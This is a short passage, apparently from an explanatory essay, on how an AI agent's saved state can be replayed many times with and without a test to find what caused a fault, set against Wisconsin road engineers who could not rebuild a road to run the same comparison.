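It can also replay the work to find out what caused a fault. If it saved the program's state before step 140, it can run the agent from that point 50 times with the test and 50 times without, and count the faults in each set. Wisconsin's engineers couldn't rebuild the same road over a better base to see whether it would still crack.
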